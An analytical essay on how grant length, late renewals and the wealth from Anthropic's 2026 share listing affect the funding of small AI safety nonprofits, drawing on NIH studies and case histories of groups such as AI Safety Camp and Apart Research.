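Even a group whose grant is renewed on time spends much of the year planning for the chance that it won't be. Suppose a nonprofit needs three years to develop a way to monitor AI agents. It would recruit people and build software in the first year, run experiments in the second, and test the method on stronger models in the third. If its grant lasts one year and its funder takes five months to decide and pay, it has to apply for renewal in month seven, when it has some software but no results.

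A nonprofit's leaders could make a stronger funding application by proposing a project that produces a paper within six months instead of a longer one. The shorter project may be worth doing, but they would be choosing it for its timing. If they do this every year, the group never starts the longer project.

Uncertain funding also makes hiring harder. Someone who joins four months into a one-year grant can count on only eight months' pay, and may prefer a permanent job at an AI company. If a nonprofit waits until the grant is renewed for another year before advertising, and recruitment takes four months, the new researcher can still count on only eight months' pay.

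Computing often costs less if the buyer commits to it in advance. In a hypothetical example, a group pays $500,000 a year to rent processors as it needs them, and the supplier offers the same processors for $350,000 a year on a three-year contract. The contract would save $450,000 over the three years. But if the grant ends after one year, the group still owes $700,000 for processors it has no staff to use. A cautious director would therefore keep renting as needed, at the higher price.

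Fundraising also takes up leaders' time. If a director costs $400,000 a year and spends a quarter of the year raising money, that fundraising costs $100,000, or 5% of a $2 million budget. Remmelt Ellen helps run AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme for people new to the field. He says stable funding would let him plan for the long term instead of "organising on the fly".

### Late grants in biomedical research

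Nobody seems to have measured these effects in AI safety nonprofits. The best evidence comes from American biomedical laboratories, many of which depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH's main research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the head of the laboratory has to apply to renew it. Even when the NIH approves the renewal, the money sometimes arrives after the old grant has expired.

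*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose grants were renewed more than 30 days late with those renewed on time. All of them eventually got the money. Over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant expired, laboratories with a single R01 and a late renewal spent 52% less than those renewed on time. In the worst month they spent 96% less, and they took about nine months after the expiry to catch up. Most of the cut was in payments to staff. Laboratories with more than one R01 kept their spending stable.

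*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax and census records to track what happened to laboratory staff when grant renewals were late. More than a fifth of renewals between 2005 and 2018 came over 30 days late. After a delay, people in laboratories with one R01 became 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to have no job in the United States, and the increase lasted at least five years. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the people who lost American employment because of a delay seem to have left the country. Those who still worked in the United States earned 20% less than people whose laboratories had no delay. Employment didn't change for professors or for anyone in a laboratory with several grants.

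The evidence that delays led to job losses is fairly strong. The NIH may have delayed the projects it liked least, and weaker laboratories might have lost people anyway, but the main results held up when Tham and colleagues accounted for how often each laboratory had resubmitted its application. If the delayed laboratories had simply been worse, those with several grants should also have lost staff, and they did not. It is less clear whether delays reduced the amount of research, because Tham's estimates for publications were too imprecise.

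Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. A funder that cuts its delay from four months to two may therefore save fewer jobs than it expects. People may start looking for other work as soon as they doubt the money will come. One laboratory head described a technician who had moved to another job by the time the grant was secure.

A second grant gave almost complete protection. This supports having more than one funder, although both grants usually came from the same agency. The protection seems to have come from the grants expiring at different times. A nonprofit that depends on Coefficient might get some of the same protection, at least against delays, from two grants with different end dates.

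A small nonprofit is in some ways more exposed to a funding gap than a university laboratory. A university generally keeps employing its professors through a gap and can sometimes give a graduate student a teaching job. The head of a small nonprofit is often paid from the same grant as everyone else. The Good Science Project notes in *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* that scientists, unlike businesses, generally have no customers and can't borrow to cover a late payment. Most AI safety nonprofits are in the same position.

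A nonprofit with general support can save some of it for a funding gap, and its staff may have better alternatives than laboratory staff do. A safety researcher who leaves for an AI company will probably earn more and may continue doing safety research there. The nonprofit loses as much as a laboratory would when a researcher leaves, but the field may lose less.

### Whether longer grants make research bolder

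In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and the NIH advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and believed that the NIH would have ended his funding abruptly if he had no strong results by the time of renewal. The project succeeded, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) suspected that few scientists would take such a risk, and tested whether a different kind of grant leads more of them to do so.

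One study compared NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. The institute appointed scientists for five years and typically renewed them at least once. It chose people instead of projects, so its scientists could change direction when an idea failed. If it dropped someone, it kept paying for two more years while that person looked for other money. An NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project. The study followed a small sample of 73 Howard Hughes scientists, appointed between 1993 and 1995, through 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

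The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. This suggests that they took bigger risks, because scientists who were simply better should have had fewer failures. But the institute's support was also larger and more prestigious, and came with better feedback, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the length of the support.

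In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked professors at about 150 American universities and research institutions to imagine receiving a grant of a random size and length, and to say how it would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not those without tenure, more willing to take risks. They also made professors overall less concerned with speed. But changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

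In the same survey, the value of a grant to the average professor was roughly proportional to A^0.8 × D^0.2, where A is the amount and D is the duration. By this formula, doubling the amount makes a grant about 74% more valuable, while doubling the duration makes it only about 15% more valuable. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant one year longer.

The survey's findings count against the idea that longer grants would transform research, but AI safety groups face a different choice from the one in the survey. A longer grant in the survey meant the same money spread over more years. A nonprofit that moves from a one-year grant to a three-year one normally gets about three times as much money and can promise its staff three years of work. Longer grants made only professors with secure jobs more willing to take risks, so a three-year grant might encourage risk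 in a nonprofit by providing some of that security. It might also change little, because junior researchers need publications for their next job however long the current grant lasts.

### Groups that ran short of money

AI Safety Camp has depended on repeated appeals for funding. Its organisers ran the ninth edition, in early 2024, without funds, and wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they couldn't afford to do it again. Donors had offered €5,000 and $7,000, but the $7,000 would go back to them unless the camp raised another $21,000. The organisers asked Manifund for two more weeks and eventually raised $65,500 there, plus $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in speculation grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The tenth edition attracted 405 applications for 32 projects, but in January 2025 the organisers were appealing for funding again.

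Apart Research, which holds weekend research competitions and helps the best participants publish their work, made a larger appeal in 2025. It had money until June and asked for $954,800 to keep eight people employed for a year. The table shows what both groups said they would do with different sums.

| Group | Sum raised | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $15,000 | Support 10 projects, without a full programme |
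| AI Safety Camp | $40,000 | Run a full edition with 25 projects |
| AI Safety Camp | $70,000 | Pay a third organiser and run 35 projects |
| AI Safety Camp | $300,000 | Pay participants and run 40 projects |
| Apart Research | $120,000 | Cut staff and all programmes, but keep developing automated tools |
| Apart Research | $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months |
| Apart Research | $477,400 | Continue to the end of 2025 |
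| Apart Research | $954,800 | Continue into 2026 |

If AI Safety Camp had raised $40,000, it could have added about $21,000 left over from earlier camps and paid two organisers $30,500 each. The third organiser, Linda Linsefors, was stepping down, and the others could replace her only if they raised more. *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025) announced the next camp for January to April 2026, and that camp went ahead. For the twelfth camp, AI Safety Camp asked for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs, and another $54,000 so that it could plan further ahead.

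AI Safety Camp had other problems besides a lack of money. Austin Chen made a small donation but hesitated to give more because he had no direct knowledge of the camp's quality and disliked its projects on stopping or pausing AI, which Ellen supported. Someone else said he would have considered filling the funding gap himself if he had thought better of Ellen's reasoning. Linsefors replied that Ellen hadn't accepted any project that she would have rejected. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an organiser admitted that criticising Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies had not improved the camp's chances of getting its funding, but stood by the criticism.

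In the discussion under Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025), John Salter suspected that payments to participants made up most of the camp's costs and brought little of the benefit. Linsefors calculated that these payments were 76% of the full budget. Another reader thought the $300,000 goal made donors overlook the $15,000 minimum, and warned that the organisers could not keep threatening to close.

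Chen also wondered whether the camp was in a vicious circle, with organisers leaving for lack of money and donors then hesitating because the organisers had left. If so, a lack of money can cause the weaknesses that donors later give as reasons for refusing. Ellen considers the third and fourth editions the worst. Both had tiny budgets, but he was also burned out during one and had to move the other online because of the pandemic.

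Apart blamed both its funders and itself in its reply to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. It had expected the Long-Term Future Fund to renew its grant because it had exceeded the requirements of the last one. According to Apart, the grantmaker rated its application second-highest of those they handled, but the fund was short of money and refused because of the size of the request. Other funders replied late, which left little time for a public appeal. Apart could get money for specific research projects quite easily, but only a few funders would pay for its general work of bringing people into the field.

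Apart also admitted that it had planned its growth assuming donations would keep rising as they had from 2022 to 2024. It said it should have watched its funders' finances more closely and relied less on past success to predict their decisions. One reader asked why it had no cash reserve. A reserve covering six months' costs would have been about $477,000, or 70% of the roughly $680,000 Apart had raised in the previous year. To save that much, it would have had to grow far more slowly, or not at all, for a long time.

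Apart Research survived, but it changed its priorities and reorganised its staff. Its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding*, Apart again asked for money to expand.

Arkose encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to move into AI safety. By June 2025 its staff had spoken to 311 of them, and 78% said that the first call had sped up their involvement, though this is their own judgement. Over the previous year Arkose had applied to every major funder of such work. *Arkose is closing* explains that the organisation had a short runway and little or no feedback, and that its staff preferred to close rather than change their plans radically to suit funders. The funders may have had good reasons that they didn't share. Uncertain funding encourages organisations to drift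 towards fundable projects, which Arkose avoided by closing.

The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, also closed in 2025 for lack of money. It had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices had accepted its changes to draft bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it several times, but it had few other places to apply because it was a lobbying group.

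A former employee of the Center for AI Policy at first blamed funders' refusals on their dislike of advocacy, but came to give more weight to the group's own weaknesses after several people who knew the funders said these mattered more. The group had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and two members of its founding team had left early. As far as the former employee knew, every funder had at least looked at the group briefly before refusing. A commenter on Apart's appeal also knew of funders who were happy to disagree with Open Philanthropy but had considered the group and declined.

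Having few funders made each refusal more dangerous for this group, but additional funders might have refused too. The former employee complained that funders judging advocacy favored immediate, concrete results, which put work with distant and uncertain benefits at a disadvantage. A technical research group with a three-year plan has the same difficulty when it applies for its first renewal.

These accounts come mainly from the groups themselves, and funders rarely give their side in public. The evidence of harm is strongest for Apart and the camp, where plans changed with the amount of money available. The weakest evidence is for the claim that the groups that closed deserved to survive.

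### Reserves and staged hiring

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, has published two budgets for 2026. Much of its research isn't technical, but it still has to decide how many researchers to hire before it knows how much money it will have. The table uses figures from Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The last row divides the budget by the number of staff, so it includes events and overheads as well as pay.

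| | Baseline | Expansion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1M | $5.1M | $1.0M |
| Full-time staff, or equivalent | 12.93 | 16.02 | 3.09 |
| Cost per staff member | $317,000 | $318,000 | $324,000 |

Each extra staff member would cost about as much as an existing one. The third figure is approximate because Forethought rounded both budgets to the nearest $100,000, so the true cost could be between about $290,000 and $360,000.

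When Forethought made its appeal, it had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. If it had moved to the expansion budget in January and raised nothing more, the money would have run out in early October, assuming even spending through the year. It asked for $2.4 million to continue the baseline until June 2027, or $3.9 million to pay for the expansion as well. The $1.5 million difference consists of $1 million for 2026 and $500,000 for the first half of 2027. Hiring three more people would therefore require raising about $1 million more in every later year too.

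Forethought expected to hire at least three researchers, and perhaps more if donations allowed. This is a simple form of staged hiring, in which a group decides in advance which jobs it will fill at each level of funding. The group can start recruiting for the first jobs immediately and contact the next candidates when a grant arrives, though good candidates may not wait that long.

A group can also set a minimum runway and hire only as many people as that minimum allows. For example, a group with six researchers, each costing $400,000 a year, spends $200,000 a month, so $2.4 million gives it 12 months' runway. If its minimum is nine months, it can hire two more researchers, which would raise its spending to $267,000 a month and cut its runway to nine months. A third hire would cut the runway to eight months, so the group has to wait for its next grant before making it. The rule protects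 existing staff, but if the grant arrives as expected, the group will have gone several months without a ninth researcher unnecessarily.

Large reserves have drawbacks. Donors may conclude that a group with a year's spending in the bank doesn't need a gift. Money held in reserve also funds no research, which is a serious loss if, as Coefficient believes, an organisation can do more with money today than in two years.

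Groups could keep less in reserve if a funder promised to cover late renewals. Ten groups that each spend $2 million a year and hold six months' costs have $10 million in reserve between them. If no more than three of them ever had a late renewal at the same time, a shared reserve of $3 million would give the same protection. This would work for ordinary delays, but not if a major funder collapsed as FTX did, because all ten might then need help at once.

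### Grants of two and three years

A long grant reduces the need for such precautions. FAR.AI's three-year grant from Coefficient will last until about autumn 2028 if it began when Coefficient recommended it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually, commitments that a group with a one-year grant could hardly make.

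Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant of $68 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Redwood Research has over $70 million for two years, so it will have to think about renewal sooner than Epoch, but it can still start experiments that take longer than a year.

Multiyear grants postpone the uncertainty but don't end it. Tham found that laboratories with multiyear NIH grants spent at a steady rate until the final year, then gradually cut back. A group with three-year grants is in its final year about a third of the time, while a group with one-year grants always is. Funding can also drop further when a multiyear grant ends. If Coefficient didn't renew Epoch's grant, Epoch would have to find about $23 million a year elsewhere or shrink. A funder can reduce the problem by deciding a year before the grant ends whether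 to renew it.

A funder that commits to a research group for three years may find that the research has become less useful. A new kind of AI model might make the group's method irrelevant, an AI company might solve the problem first, or the group's best people might leave. The funder might also discover a better group after it has promised the money.

A funder choosing between a three-year grant and annual grants can compare how much money each is likely to waste. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, and each year there is a 15% chance that its work stops being worth funding. With a three-year grant, the funder can expect to waste 15% of the second year's money and about 28% of the third's, or $855,000 in total. Annual grants avoid this waste, but if the group loses the equivalent of three months' work to applications, departures and overcautious planning at each renewal, two renewals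 cost $1 million. On these invented figures, the three-year grant is slightly better. It would be worse if the yearly chance of failure were above about 18%, or if renewals were quick and nearly certain.

The funder could also promise three years but keep the right to stop after an annual review, as long as it paid for another six months. This would reduce the expected waste to less than $280,000, and staff would always have time to find other work or funders. Similarly, the Howard Hughes institute gives scientists it drops two more years of payments. Coefficient limited its risk differently, by making part of Resolution's grant conditional.

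Rapid progress in AI strengthens the arguments both for and against multi-year grants. Coefficient thinks that AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. If so, a three-year grant could cover most of the time in which the research matters, and spending a third of it being cautious would be a serious loss. But a detailed plan written in 2026 is also more likely to be out of date by 2028. General support lets a group change its plans, but the funder then has to trust the group's judgement for longer, which is easier with Redwood than with a group it has only just met.

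Small groups are less likely to get long grants, even though three years' support for a five-person group would cost about $6 million, less than a tenth of Epoch's grant. If each annual renewal takes a grantmaker 60 hours, a three-year grant would also avoid two renewals and free 120 hours for new applicants.

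## Whether the new AI fortunes will reach small organisations

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees have promised to give much of their stock to charity, and some of them have friends or former colleagues at AI safety nonprofits. A tiny fraction of this money would greatly increase the budgets of small research groups, but almost none of it is available yet, and much of it will probably go to other causes.

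### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price this was worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. That is more than 100 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. However, the pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The founders may also have other causes in mind. In January the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about the pledge as a response to extreme concentrations of wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*).

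Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright rather than a charity, so it can pay people directly as well as support nonprofits. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political contributions. The board can choose to add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half, and the next opportunity would come at $124.50 a share.

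In October, stockholders had not yet approved the 5% allocation to the fund, and later reports differ on whether the fund has received the shares. The Associated Press still described the allocation as a plan. TechCrunch, whose figures appear in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, reported that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of stock. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees give, and one for every share from newer employees. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so longer-serving employees must have pledged about two-thirds of the $23 billion.

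Employees also gain influence by pledging stock to charity. They get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Together with the founders, they can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. An employee might therefore pledge a lot of stock without having a particular charity in mind.

The table gives each promise at the offer price. The last three values convert TechCrunch's estimates, which assume about $95 a share.

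| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112B | Voluntary and revocable | Up to 29% from mid-May 2027 at the latest, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $70B | Anthropic owns the fund and decides how to use it | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges | About $20B | Depends on employees keeping their word | Mostly from spring 2027 |
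| Company match | About $46B | Anthropic has reserved the shares, but employees have to give first | Depends on employees' gifts |

These add up to about $250 billion, or 17% of the company. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. It may be including stock that employees have already given, or counting its shares differently.

### What donors can give now

Anthropic's insiders agreed not to sell most of their stock right after the IPO. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The Associated Press reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares until spring.

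The founders have to wait longer, but the underwriters bought some of their stock the day after trading began. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each sold them more than $280 million of shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The dates in the table come from the preliminary prospectus, as described in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

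Some insiders already have a lot of cash. Under the preliminary prospectus, insiders other than the founders, including current and former employees, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. If they sold all of them and gave 1% of the pre-tax proceeds to AI safety, they would give about $260 million, or three-quarters of what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Current and former employees could also sell in February, when Anthropic arranged for buyers to purchase up to $6 billion of their stock.

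It is much harder to say how much money has reached AI safety groups. Anthropic's own recent gifts and commitments have mostly been for other purposes. It gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco and committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on workers. It is also paying for fellows to work at nonprofits. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude. The cash comes to about $4 million. Some of the hosts may do safety research, but $10,000 would fund a researcher who costs $400,000 a year for about nine days.

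Employees' personal gifts are hard to trace. A donor-advised fund publishes the grants it makes, but not which donor recommended them. A group may know that an Anthropic employee gave it $100,000, but outsiders cannot add up all such gifts.

The Public Benefit Fund may do little for independent safety research. Anthropic already funds safety research internally and says it will keep that work in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefits. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic has suggested using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. The company's example of a problem that may need bolder action was AI's effect on jobs. These terms allow a grant to a safety group but don't guarantee one.

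### The OpenAI Foundation's giving

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its fortune, so its funding doesn't depend on employees keeping a pledge. Its stake of about 26% in OpenAI was worth roughly $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion earlier in 2026. The earlier figure of $130 billion was based on a lower valuation.

The foundation has announced much more than it has paid. Its gifts to community nonprofits in 2025 came to about 0.03% of the value of its stake at the time. The 2024 grant to Berkeley is still its clearest known support for technical AI safety. Even if it pays out the $1 billion it has promised for 2026, it will have spent less than 0.5% of its current wealth.

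If the foundation's AI resilience programme got $250 million of that $1 billion and divided it equally between biosecurity, the safety of young users and the safety of models, research on model safety would get about $83 million. That would make the foundation one of the larger funders of technical safety, but these shares are invented because the foundation hasn't published real ones. It has hired Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient, to lead its life sciences work, so its health grants may grow sooner.

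Most of the foundation's wealth is also in a company whose shares don't trade publicly. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public but doesn't plan to list before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The foundation can still sell shares privately, so this needn't stop it from giving $1 billion a year. The more immediate problem for a small group is that the foundation had no open call for safety research by the middle of the year.

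### From a new donor to a small group

Suppose an early Anthropic employee gives 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price, and qualifies for the three-to-one match. If the matching shares go to the same organisation, the gift becomes $3.3 million, enough to fund a five-person group for more than a year and a half. But the money may not get through every step needed to reach such a group.

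| Route | Who chooses the group | Where the money can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gift | The donor | The donor has never heard of the group, or the group can't accept shares |
| Donor-advised fund | The donor, at any later time | In the account, which has no deadline for grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | Longview's advisers suggest groups or choose them for its funds | Advisers have no time to assess the group |
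| Coefficient Giving | Coefficient's grantmakers, for donors who join its funds | The donor gives less than $250,000 a year, or the group waits for review |
| Manifund | The donor, or a regrantor | Nobody with money reads the proposal |

The employee is likely to start with a donor-advised fund, because Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, such as Daffy. Once the shares are in the account, the employee has no tax reason to give the money to charities quickly and can decide later between causes such as AI safety and malaria.

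Donors who ask Coefficient for help can join a fund for a single cause, such as AI safety. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from outside donors in recent years, but that money was for global health and wellbeing. Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise people who want to give large sums to AI safety. All four could direct money to small groups, but an adviser placing $3.3 million can finish sooner by recommending one large group than ten small ones.

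The money may also arrive too late. If the employee has to wait until late May 2027 to give most of her shares, then takes three months to get advice and another month to pay, the grant arrives at the end of September. A group with six months' runway in late November 2026 would have closed in May. To stay open until the grant arrives, it would need bridge funding from an existing funder.

### Project Tailwind

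Coefficient is preparing for the new donors by trying to increase the number of organisations that can use their money. Through Project Tailwind, it looks for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations and funds them first to develop an idea and then to build the organisation. Ryan Fugate, who also helped speed up Coefficient's grantmaking, led the work.

Coefficient Giving particularly wants to attract staff at the leading AI companies, because it thinks many of them could achieve more by starting their own projects. The flotation may help, because an engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to leave a well-paid job and spend a year on a project that might fail. But she may stay until she can sell the rest of her shares, so the number of suitable founders available may peak in the second half of 2027.

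An organisation that starts now could have staff and results by the time new donors are looking for somewhere to give. If the project backed ten ideas at the full $2 million each and three organisations at $20 million each, it would cost $80 million, about 8% of Coefficient's planned AI commitments for 2026.

Tailwind doesn't solve the funding problems of existing groups that can't renew their grants. It may even make things harder for them, because the new organisations will want to hire the same researchers and will soon need renewals too. But a wealthy former engineer who founds a safety organisation knows other wealthy engineers, and might raise money from people an existing group would never meet.

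### Whether money will be plentiful

The best evidence that money will be plentiful is an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 1% of that went to technical AI safety, it would be about $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. But the Associated Press calls the estimate "napkin math", and donors may never give much of the money they intend to give.

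How much small groups would get depends on several other guesses. If the founders kept their pledge, valued at the offer price, and gave away 5% of it each year, they would give $5.6 billion in a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, and a tenth of the AI safety money went to small groups, those groups would get $56 million a year. This is more than three times the $17 million that the small-grant funds described earlier gave in the first ten months of 2026. If only 1% went to AI safety and small groups still got a tenth of it, they would get less than $6 million a year.

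Other causes are competing for the same gifts. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good, has many supporters at Anthropic, and its causes also include poverty and animal welfare. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities for neglected causes are already talking to potential donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects more money for such work.

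Some donors have reacted by giving more now. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a programme for detecting new pathogens, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money will reach his preferred charities next year, his own donations do more good this year. Suppose each doubling of a group's budget does the same amount of good, and the group has $2 million this year and will have $6 million next year. An extra $200,000 then does about three times as much good this year as next. If the budget has only an even chance of growing to $6 million and otherwise stays at $2 million, giving now still does about 1.5 times as much good.

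This argument gives existing funders a strong reason to keep small groups open through 2027. It helps the groups themselves less, because they can't spend money that hasn't arrived, and a donor who hears that billions are coming may conclude that her $50,000 no longer matters.

### Whether advice will be the limit

If the money does arrive, donors may not know whom to give it to. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that deploying philanthropic money "is hard". David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually but says very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. Someone running an AI company has little time to read proposals from very small research groups.

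Fundraisers are adapting to the new AI fortunes. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative has got to know a couple of Anthropic employees, but he thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more. He tries to be "gentle and slow", since many others will be contacting the same future billionaires. A small AI safety group with no fundraiser is at a disadvantage, and the few grantmakers and advisers who know the field already have more applicants than they can assess.

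The bottleneck may be smaller for AI safety than for other causes. Employees of AI companies can judge some technical proposals better than most professional grantmakers. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and strong critic of effective altruism, would welcome gifts from Anthropic's staff to improve their own industry, because they know it well. Many of these employees also know safety researchers personally. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, says people working in AI are already giving.

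The size of their pledges may suit small groups too. If about 2,650 employees have pledged $23 billion, the average is roughly $8.7 million each, before the match. An employee who gave that away over ten years would give $870,000 a year, close to the average grant from Coefficient's technical team. The pledges must be very uneven, with a few early employees holding much of the stock, but hundreds of donors could still each pay for a large part of a small group's budget. Shorb also expects mid-sized donors to matter a great deal.

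Donors at Anthropic could make decisions without waiting for Coefficient. If 30 of them each gave $500,000 a year to a small group they knew well, those groups would get $15 million a year with almost no work from professional grantmakers. But the money would go mainly to people the donors already know, so a good group in Nairobi or Prague might get nothing. Donors can also misjudge a friend's ability to run an organisation, even if they understand the research well.

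### Whether donors will favour work that suits AI companies

A donor who still works at Anthropic or owns its shares has reasons to avoid funding research that could harm the company. Someone who holds $10 million in Anthropic stock loses $100,000 if a critical report lowers the share price by 1%. An employee may also be reluctant to fund criticism of her colleagues, even if it wouldn't affect the share price.

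Critics expect Anthropic money to distort the whole field by going to technical research that companies find useful, with little going to groups that want to slow or stop AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. He has argued for helping companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". He may sincerely think this approach is the most effective, but it also suits his employer.

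The conflict is clearest for groups that check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do these reviews. Such a nonprofit's budget could then depend on people who own Anthropic shares, even though it owned none itself. Even if the donors never interfered, the public might not trust a favourable review.

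There is evidence on the other side. Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 by March 2026 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI regulation, according to Transformer, and the company itself had given $20 million to a group that backs such candidates. These gifts show that people at Anthropic will pay for some limits on their industry, though perhaps only those they consider reasonable. Elmore's accusation concerns Coefficient, which also turns down many groups that have no dispute with Anthropic. A donor's financial interest also shrinks as she sells or gives away her shares. Tuna and Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally.

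This bias would probably bring most small technical groups more money, since companies generally want better safety methods. The groups most likely to lose are those whose research might show that a model shouldn't be released, and those that refuse such gifts on principle, as METR does. If Anthropic's employees paid for much of the research that companies favour, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could make up for these losses by spending more on work that those employees avoid. But the older funders would have to notice the change and disagree with the new donors about what matters.

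### If share prices fall

Anthropic's shares reached $111.53 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Five days later they had fallen as low as $79.42. The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the higher price and $107 billion at the lower. The $43 billion difference is more than 40 times Coefficient's planned AI commitments for the year.

The same change in share price can affect a small group. If a donor promises 25,000 shares, the group might expect $2.8 million at the highest price and receive just under $2 million at the lowest. The difference would pay two researchers for a year. If the group hired them because of the promise and the price then fell, it would have to let them go or find the money elsewhere.

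Anthropic's share price may face more selling pressure just as employees become free to donate. By mid-May 2027, up to 3 billion more shares could become eligible for sale at once, about three times as many as Anthropic offered in the flotation. Holders won't sell all of them, and investors already know the dates, so the price won't necessarily fall.

A general collapse in AI shares would be worse, because it would reduce several sources of money at once. Anthropic's staff and founders would have less to give, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the Anthropic shares that Tuna and Moskovitz put into a nonprofit would lose value. Even a group with grants from three of these sources would still depend on the price of AI companies. People who had left secure jobs to join the field would compete for the remaining money, as they did after the FTX Future Fund closed.

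However, Kaufman argues that gifts from Anthropic employees differ from FTX's because the donors earned their stock legitimately, so recipients wouldn't have to return them even if the whole industry collapsed. A group that sells donated shares on arrival no longer has to worry about their price, but spending money before it arrives is still risky.

A fall in a company's share price in its first week of trading is weak evidence about the long run. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and that stock later paid for most of Good Ventures' grants. A group can prepare for shares to rise or fall by treating pledged shares as worth nothing until it has sold them, and by hiring permanent staff only with cash or signed grants. It would grow more slowly than the new donors might allow, but with a year's money in the bank it could survive a fall in the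 market and still expand when the gifts came.
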